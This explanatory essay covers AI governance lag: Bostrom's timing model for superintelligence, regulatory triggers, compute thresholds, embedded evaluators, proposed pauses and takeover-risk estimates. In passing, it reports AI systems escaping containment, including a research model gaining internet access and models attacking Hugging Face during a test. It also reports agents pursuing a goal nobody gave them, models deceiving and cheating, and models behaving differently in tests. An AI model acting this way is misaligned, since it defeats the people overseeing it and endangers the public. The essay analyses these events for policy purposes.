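Measures that build resilience, such as better software security, are useful even if there is never a threat of AI catastrophe. They work well for harms that society can absorb and recover from, but they can't help after a loss that is permanent for everyone. Attackers may also adopt AI quickly even though it spreads slowly through ordinary businesses.

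### The cost of delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book did much to spread concern about AI, has since argued against waiting too long to develop superintelligence. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares people today to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day. Superintelligence might cure their diseases and reverse ageing, so during a long delay many people would die whom it might have saved.

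Bostrom's simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, if nothing goes wrong. If x is the chance that it immediately kills everybody, building it raises average life expectancy as long as:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. If success extended the average remaining life to only 60 years, the limit would fall to 33%. The calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it, so it doesn't address whether a delay would be better still.

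Bostrom finds the best delay by comparing the lives lost while people wait with the improvement in safety. If people have 40 years left on average and their risk of dying never changes, 2.5% of them die each year. Waiting another year is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by more than 2.5% of its present level. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% and each year's work halves it. The chance of success rises from 80% to 90% in the first year, to 95% in the second and to 97.5% in the third. The third year's relative gain is 2.6%, just above the threshold, so the best delay is about three years.

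In most versions of Bostrom's model, the best delay is no more than a few years. The best delay is longest when safety research progresses at a moderate rate, because waiting is pointless if progress is very slow and soon becomes unnecessary if it is very fast. If safety progress speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study, it is often best to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. It is better still to base the length of the pause on the results of safety tests.

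The model overestimates the harm of a short pause. Its death rate of 2.5% a year is about three times the real one, since 170,000 deaths a day come to less than 1% of the world's population a year. It also spreads deaths evenly across ages, although most people die late in life. With the real death rate, the best delay in the example would be about four years instead of three.

A more serious limitation is that Bostrom counts only people alive now. Extinction would also prevent all future generations, and if their lives matter, even a delay of several decades is a tiny loss by comparison. When *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* appeared on an online forum, it included a warning about this omission. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, still reads the paper as an argument for speeding up AI, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

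Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when they need one. An exemption for national security could move the work into secret military projects. Better chips and algorithms could accumulate during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends. Enforcement might require a system of control that outlasts the danger. Some of these problems are much worse for a worldwide ban than for a three-month test before release, so they don't count equally against every kind of early action.

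### Where the two sides part

People disagree partly about the chance of catastrophe. In the worked example, when the permanent loss is 1,000 times one period's benefit, releasing now is best only if the chance of that loss is below about 0.1%, so someone who puts the chance at 1% should want to wait and someone who puts it at 0.01% should want to release now. Narayanan and Kapoor think such estimates are too unreliable to justify drastic policies, but a government that allows the release is also relying on an estimate, at least implicitly.

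Any case for restricting AI to prevent human extinction has to account for how much the restriction would reduce that risk. It also has to account for the chance that the restriction itself causes a catastrophe, for instance by helping a dictator gain control of the technology. Otherwise, almost any probability of extinction would seem to justify waiting, however long it takes.

People also disagree about whether waiting produces evidence. Six months of tests may show whether a model can break into a simulated company network, but they won't show whether using a chatbot for ten years makes adults worse at mathematics. A pause without research is hard to defend on option value alone. Gans therefore says a government that chooses delay needs policies to make sure learning takes place.

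The remaining disagreement is about which mistake is easier to correct, and here the answer differs greatly from one decision to another.

| Decision | If allowing it was a mistake | If restricting it was a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights of a model that could help make biological weapons | Nobody can recall the copies | The developer can publish later, but users have lost time |
| Sell a tool for making fake sexual images of real people | Victims can't retrieve every copy | Very little is lost |
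| Let pupils use chatbots | Schools can ban them, and pupils can probably catch up | Schools can allow them, and pupils can probably catch up |
| Use AI to look for new medicines | Regulators can refuse to approve a bad drug | Patients may die before a good one arrives |

The case for early restriction is strong in the top two rows of the table, where allowing the mistake does more permanent damage than preventing it. Schools can reasonably experiment. Delaying medical research is hard to justify because drug trials already catch many dangerous mistakes before a medicine goes on sale.

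Superintelligence is a harder case because building it too soon and waiting too long could both do permanent harm. If people build it and lose control, there may be nobody left to correct the error. If they delay it for 20 years and it would have been safe, humanity can still build it, but the people who died in the meantime can't benefit. Better evidence about the risk would narrow the disagreement over whether to delay, but it wouldn't settle how much weight to give people alive now compared with everyone who might live later.

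## What could close the gap between institutions and AI?

Governments could save the most time by preparing before a danger appears. They can write into law what will trigger a response, let agencies update the rules, and employ testers who could later work for a regulator. Slowing AI development would gain a few months each time, and more in total if the leading companies had to slow down repeatedly.

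Preparation lets institutions respond sooner and slower development delays the danger, so either one shortens the governance lag.

### Deciding in advance when to act

When a new danger appears, officials can spend months arguing about whether it is serious enough to act on. A law with a trigger lets them have that argument beforehand. In Liu's example, officials would open a review if warehouse robots' operating hours rose by more than 20% in a year while workers' hours on the affected tasks fell by more than 10%. The review could lead to earlier notice for workers, retraining that firms help pay for, or a faster competition inquiry. The percentages are illustrations that nobody has tested.

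A trigger works only if somebody collects the figures. Liu would start with rough signs, such as announcements of large deployments and notices of job cuts, and replace them as companies' reports improve. Companies might also manipulate the figures; a firm close to the 20% limit could delay deploying a few robots until the next year. Liu therefore recommends records that outsiders can audit, and regular changes to the thresholds.

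Waiting for a year of data is reasonable for warehouse jobs, because a review can still help the workers. When a harm is irreversible, the trigger for action has to come before anyone is hurt, so proposals for frontier models base their triggers on facts about the model or its developer.

| Trigger | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | EU AI Act | Misses models that become more capable after training |
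| Size of the developer | Audits under the proposed FRONTIER Act | Misses a small company with a dangerous model |
| Measured ability | Voluntary reviews under the June 2026 US order | Models can behave differently in tests |
| "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Power to suspend development under the FRONTIER Act | Officials may be sure only when it is too late |

WLRN reports that the last power would belong to the US commerce secretary. It would help in an emergency that builds up over weeks, but not with a model whose weights a company had already published.

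### How computing thresholds have weakened

Computing power is an attractive trigger for regulation because a developer can estimate it before training starts, so officials needn't wait for test results. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. The developer then has extra safety duties.

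That threshold has become a poorer guide to what a model can do because it excludes the computing power the model uses after training to work through a question. Bengio and colleagues report that using more computing power at that stage has brought particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science.

Developers also need less computing power to get the same result. Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* cites an estimate that training methods become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer could match a model that had just reached the threshold two years earlier with a ninth of the computing power. The computing power that developers use for training has also been growing four- to fivefold a year, so more models exceed the threshold. A fixed threshold eventually covers many models that are no longer remarkable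 and misses some smaller ones with the abilities that originally worried legislators.

The threshold is still useful as a first filter, since the largest training runs are a sensible place to look for new dangers. The Act also lets the Commission change the threshold or classify a model on other grounds. These powers could fix much of the problem, but only if officials use them.

Tests of ability would be a better trigger if reliable tests existed. In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal for regulating frontier AI gave much more detail on how federal law would override state law than on the thresholds, the measurement methods or the bodies that would assess models. Even if Congress passed such a law quickly, there might be nobody able to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold.

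### Rules that officials can update

The EU can change the details of a law without passing a new one. The Commission writes the change as a *delegated act*, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or national governments object. For the AI Act, they have three months to object and can extend this by another three. The Commission also needs time to prepare the text, but a delegated act should usually be quicker than ordinary legislation. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act took 250 days from proposal to entry into force, which was fast for the EU.

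Much of that amendment postponed duties that companies already expected. Making rules easier to change helps institutions catch up only if the people in charge want to catch up, and they can use the same powers to weaken a rule as easily as to update it.

The experts surveyed by Ojanen and colleagues liked the power to update but doubted that officials would use it well. One said that past updates "have been slow". Others complained that the Commission had done too little to enforce or amend the EU's data protection law. Ojanen and colleagues also cite research on European telecommunications law, which remained workable through large changes in technology even though legislators' commitment to applying it flexibly weakened. They conclude that lasting political commitment matters more than clever drafting.

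Officials can also leave the details of a law to a code of practice. Independent experts drafted the EU's code for general-purpose AI in about nine months, from September 2024 to July 2025. It explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act, including how to assess and reduce systemic risks. Most of the leading American developers signed it, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

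The code is stronger than an ordinary promise because a company that refuses to sign still has to obey the Act and show how it does so. But the Commission could not enforce those duties until August 2026, and four months is too short to tell whether the code has changed what companies do. In mid-2024, before the code existed, 80% of the experts disagreed that the EU should keep relying on industry self-regulation, including codes of practice. Hardly any of them worked in industry, where support might have been higher.

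Expiry dates address the worry that a rule made early will outlast its usefulness. A legislator who doubts a rule may accept it for three years but not permanently, so an expiry date can get the first version passed sooner. But it doesn't guarantee a proper review. Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 PATRIOT Act to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. A useful AI rule could also lapse during a political dispute while it is still needed. A compromise would be to let reporting duties expire but keep an agency's power to stop a dangerous release until legislators vote to remove it.

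Preparing a draft takes little effort by comparison. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published in June 2026, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. Although a finished bill doesn't make a legislature hurry, it removes months of drafting once legislators decide to act, as American officials did with medicines in 1938.

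### Testers first, powers later

Britain employed people to test frontier models years before it had a law for them to enforce. Their work has already produced useful warnings, and Parliament could save more time by making the AI Security Institute part of a regulator. According to Mondaq, a parliamentary committee on human rights recommended in September 2026 that the institute be given a legal basis and a stronger role, alongside a new independent oversight body. OpenAI has also said the institute should be central to any British system of AI regulation.

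The main gain would be in recruitment, because the institute already has people who know how to test these models, while a new agency has to find its experts after the law passes. Legal powers would also stop companies from withholding a model from the institute, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. The risk is that companies would share less with testers who could punish them. Parliament could reduce that risk by leaving fines to a separate body.

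In September 2026 Anthropic promised a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they could check how the company trains its models and whether it keeps its safety commitments. This is more intrusive than testing models before release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) compares these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. OpenAI soon made the same commitment.

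This kind of access could shorten observational lag more than any other measure here, because an evaluator inside the company might notice an escape that the company had missed or preferred not to announce. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi praises both companies for letting evaluators in but argues that so far they have not shown them everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets. Evaluators are still useful if a company can exclude them from meetings, but they have much less power than bank supervisors.

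Governments could require such access and set reporting deadlines for companies. Under a framework that Anthropic proposed in June, developers would report serious security incidents within 15 days and publish a risk report at least every six months, according to The Decoder. They would have six months to hire an independent evaluator, and a rating and assignment system would prevent them from choosing the most lenient one.

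Under the 15-day limit, Australian officials would have learned about the Medicare breach months earlier. Reports every six months are less useful, because the best models' time horizons will roughly triple between one report and the next if they keep doubling every 3.6 months. Companies would also need to publish a report whenever a new model was much more capable than the last.

### Could regulators use AI themselves?

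If AI speeds up research in AI companies, it could also speed up the work of the agencies that supervise them. An agency could use AI to read thousands of incident reports, compare companies' safety plans or draft amendments when a threshold goes out of date. Using AI in this way can be cheap, as Roe's count of congressional statements showed. The Centre for Future Generations suggests using AI for defence too, for example to detect threats automatically.

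The time AI could save depends on what causes the delay. Suppose a law takes 36 months, of which officials spend 12 on reading and drafting and 24 on consultation and negotiation. If AI made the reading and drafting ten times as fast, the law would still take about 25 months. Legislators need some of that time to hear from the people the law will affect. AI would help more with tasks an agency can finish on its own, such as testing a model or updating technical guidance.

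A regulator would also need to be careful about whose AI it used, because a company could change or withdraw a model that its own regulator relied on. Anthropic's decision to switch off two models in June 2026 shows how suddenly this can happen. An agency could avoid this risk by running an open-weight model on its own computers. People would still have to check the results, so AI can only partly replace the technical staff that most governments lack.

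### Promises that companies can take back

Companies can act faster than any legislature, and many have set their own triggers for action. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. In these documents, a company describes how it plans to manage risks as its models become more capable, and often promises stronger safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of ability.

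Anthropic's history shows the weakness of such a promise. In 2023 the company committed to pausing if its models' abilities outran its safety measures. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, according to The Next Web's November 2026 article *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The commitment had required little of Anthropic while the dangerous abilities were some way off, and the company abandoned it as they approached, just when people outside the company would have wanted to rely on it.

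Later in the year, Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what people intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if it was not satisfied by January, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). Critics suspected the company of presenting a missed schedule as restraint. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the critics are right, which is a good reason to have evaluators inside the company.

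OpenAI paused training twice after problems with its models. On 18 August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. From 20 September to 1 October it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

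OpenAI dealt with a particular fault in eleven days, and no regulator could have ordered the change so quickly. But the pauses came after the Hugging Face breach. A company that corrects mistakes promptly is well placed to deal with reversible harm, but much less so with harm that cannot be undone.

### The calls to slow down

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies, including some chief executives and chief scientists, published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi points out that they wanted the means to slow down later and did not ask anyone to slow down now.

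The letter would therefore gain no time directly, but without such tools, an agreement to slow down might be impossible to check. Satellites can find a large data centre, but the Centre for Future Generations notes that they can't show whether a company is using it to train a harmless language model or a military system.

Others wanted a faster response. A letter from the New York State Assembly (2026) in early September called on companies to agree on a pacing plan immediately and let third parties verify it, because AI was likely to move faster than legislation. A day earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders had demanded an immediate pause in advanced AI development and a permanent ban on superintelligence. His bill would also direct the US government to work with other countries to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, Axios reports.

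A ban could gain far more time than any other proposal, but lawmakers have to define what it forbids. A summary of Sanders's bill describes superintelligence as systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance, or that could dominate humans. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill, and its president said the model might already count as artificial general intelligence. So a broad reading of the ban could cover products people already use, while a narrow reading might let a company approach superintelligence in small steps.

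In his first essay on slowing down, published on 12 September, Amodei says he thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then could not act coherently in the world and researchers could not have made much use of the extra time. Current models can deceive people, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can study those faults directly. He believes that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger if people used it to work on alignment.

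He considered the matter urgent because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because in the Hugging Face attack a group of agents had pursued a goal that nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could infect computers across the whole internet. His plan was to put evaluators inside companies, then coordinate among companies in democratic countries, then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call.

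Some campaigners had wanted a pause three years earlier so that institutions would be ready by now. Amodei's argument is about how safety researchers could have used that time, but he overlooks how it could have helped legislators. The EU, for instance, might have finished hiring its AI safety staff.

### How much time would a 90-day wait buy?

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for a law. Developers would have to assess the risks of new models, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators. A government could block models it judged unsafe. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to help develop its successor. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to the plan, an agency could extend the wait, and Anthropic already observes one of 14 days, with an exception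 for safety research.

METR's latest estimate is that the best models' time horizons double every 3.6 months, or about 110 days. The table compares the delays that companies have made or proposed with the time that some institutional steps have taken or would take.

| Delay or step | Length | Doublings at the current rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's second pause | 11 days | 0.1 |
| Anthropic's training delay | At least 6 weeks | 0.4 |
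| Proposed wait | 60 to 90 days | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| Amending the AI Act in 2026 | 8 months | 2.3 |
| Drafting the EU's code of practice | 9 months | 2.6 |
| First duties under the FRONTIER Act, after it becomes law | 12 months | 3.3 |
| AI Act, from proposal to powers over general-purpose models | 64 months | 18 |

One wait is therefore shorter than a single doubling and far too short for a legislature to pass an important law. It could still give people who are already prepared enough time to act. Testers could study the new model, software companies could repair weaknesses it had found, and a government with existing powers could issue an order. A 90-day wait would have covered the 56 days between the Mythos announcement and the June executive order, but not the further two months officials took to draft the voluntary reviews.

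Repeated waits would gain more time. Suppose a company produces a new generation of models every six months, then has to add a 90-day wait each time, and nobody makes any progress during the waits. Each generation would then take nine months, and the doubling time for time horizons would rise from 3.6 months to 5.4. Over three years, time horizons would grow about 100-fold instead of about 1,000-fold. AI would take four and a half years to reach the level otherwise expected in three, so institutions would gain 18 months.

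That is close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei wants, but the real gain would be smaller because researchers would keep working during the wait, using their own ideas and older models. If Anthropic's 14-day wait had the same full effect, it would lengthen the doubling time only from 3.6 months to 3.9.

The wait also starts rather late, because it would restrict a model only after the company had trained it. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test, and rules on how companies contain a model in training would do more to prevent another such escape. The wait also can't slow companies down until Congress passes it. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that Amodei accepts that legislation is slow and wants companies to agree on standards in the meantime.

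### Who would gain from a slowdown?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He meant that Anthropic wanted rules that would serve its own interests. The suspicion has some basis, because Anthropic had sold shares to the public less than two weeks before, and audits and resident evaluators cost a small company proportionally more than a large one. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, had already said that the industry's requests could look like "moat digging", an attempt to keep competitors out.

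The waiting period is harder to explain this way, because it would most hurt whichever company was ahead. A rival with a weaker model could use those 60 to 90 days to catch up. Freedom Bunker quotes Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the wait could erase most of a lead. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and victims to keep their right to sue, while a company trying to escape regulation would probably ask for the opposite.

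Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the people who profit from the race set its speed. This is a good argument against a voluntary scheme, and also an argument for passing a law. Amodei now says nobody should rely on self-regulation alone.

Self-regulation also has a practical problem. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the companies may all prefer a slower race, but none can slow down alone without falling behind. An agreement to slow down together could break competition law, which exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei asked for a narrow exemption to discuss safety, and Ferguson was "deeply suspicious" of such requests. A compulsory wait would largely avoid the problem, because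 each company would be obeying the law instead of making a deal with its competitors.

Financial commitments also make any long pause harder. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade and can't cancel about 80% of it, according to *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams. Spread evenly over the decade, the part it can't cancel comes to about $800 million a week. The company would not lose all of that during a pause in training, because it could still use the machines to serve customers. But investors who had paid for faster models would want to know when the pause would end.

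Delay generally makes useful discoveries arrive later, and Amodei feels this personally, since his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years afterwards. The proposed wait would limit this harm. A new model could not help build its successor for up to 90 days, but once it had passed its safety tests, the wait itself would not stop scientists from using it to look for medicines. A general pause or a permanent ban would harm patients much more.

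Others think the plan is too weak. After the November essay, Greg Casar, who is sponsoring the ban with Sanders, said Congress must forbid AI too powerful for humans to control (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*). In thezvi's view, the audits might have no force, because a company could write a risk report that met the rules but revealed little. He says Anthropic has already written one framework to satisfy a California law while keeping its own separate policy.

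### Would China slow down too?

President Trump rejected the September call on the grounds that "whoever wins AI, wins". The best argument against a slowdown by one country is that it could lose its lead. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If only the Americans waited 90 days with each generation, and Chinese companies kept their current pace, a six-month lead would disappear after two generations and a 12-month lead after four.

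The calculation probably exaggerates the loss. Chinese developers have much less computing power, and because they learn partly from American models, they might slow down too if the Americans did. Amodei would protect the lead by tightening export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and by guarding models against theft. But measures that make an American slowdown safer may also make an agreement with China less likely. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude the country from global governance.

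The European experts expected this sort of difficulty when Ojanen and colleagues surveyed them in 2024. About 86% thought it desirable to have strong global institutions for AI by the end of the decade, whether through treaties or through bodies such as the UN, but only 28% thought it likely. Those figures represent roughly 18 people out of 21 and 6 out of 22, so they are only a rough guide to opinion. About half the experts also wanted severe limits on the development of larger models within a few years, but 82% thought such limits unlikely or were neutral about the chances.

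They had more hope for cooperation on technical standards than for the UN. More modest steps toward cooperation have begun. Amodei credits the White House with moving to set up a line for the United States and China to report AI incidents to each other. The line would not slow AI development, but if a model escaped in one country, officials in the other could hear about it within hours and have less reason to mistake it for an attack.

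### What might a serious effort achieve?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies how AI systems could escape control, has tried to quantify the value of political effort. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimates the chance of an AI takeover at several levels of effort. In Plan D, which is roughly the present situation, a small team inside each company works on safety with limited resources. In Plan A, governments enforce a strong international agreement and slow development down.

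| | Plan D | Plan A | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | About 45% | About 7% | 84% |
| Revised estimate (2026) | About 45% | About 19% | 58% |

These figures are one researcher's judgement, because there have been no AI takeovers from which to calculate a rate. Many experts think the chance is far below 45% whatever governments do. Greenblatt's estimate for Plan A also nearly tripled in less than a year, which shows how uncertain the numbers are. He still believes that a determined effort would remove more than half the risk, and that a substantial danger would remain after the best response he considers realistic enough to plan for.

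The estimates can't show how much of the reduction would come from slower development and how much from better institutions, because Plan A includes both. The two also depend on each other, since inspectors are needed to check that companies obey a slowdown, and a slowdown would give them the time they need to learn how to examine each new model.

Plan A is also unlikely to happen soon. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that Greenblatt helped to write, depends on an agreement between the United States and China by 2029. If a campaign raised the chance of Plan A by five percentage points, takeover risk would fall by about 1.3 points under the revised figures. This would be an enormous benefit if the estimates are even roughly right, but it is much less than the fall from 45% to 19% might suggest. Greenblatt gives particular weight to improving the less ambitious plans, which depend heavily on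 the staff and leaders of AI companies. Secure computers, better tests and real access for evaluators are possible without a treaty.
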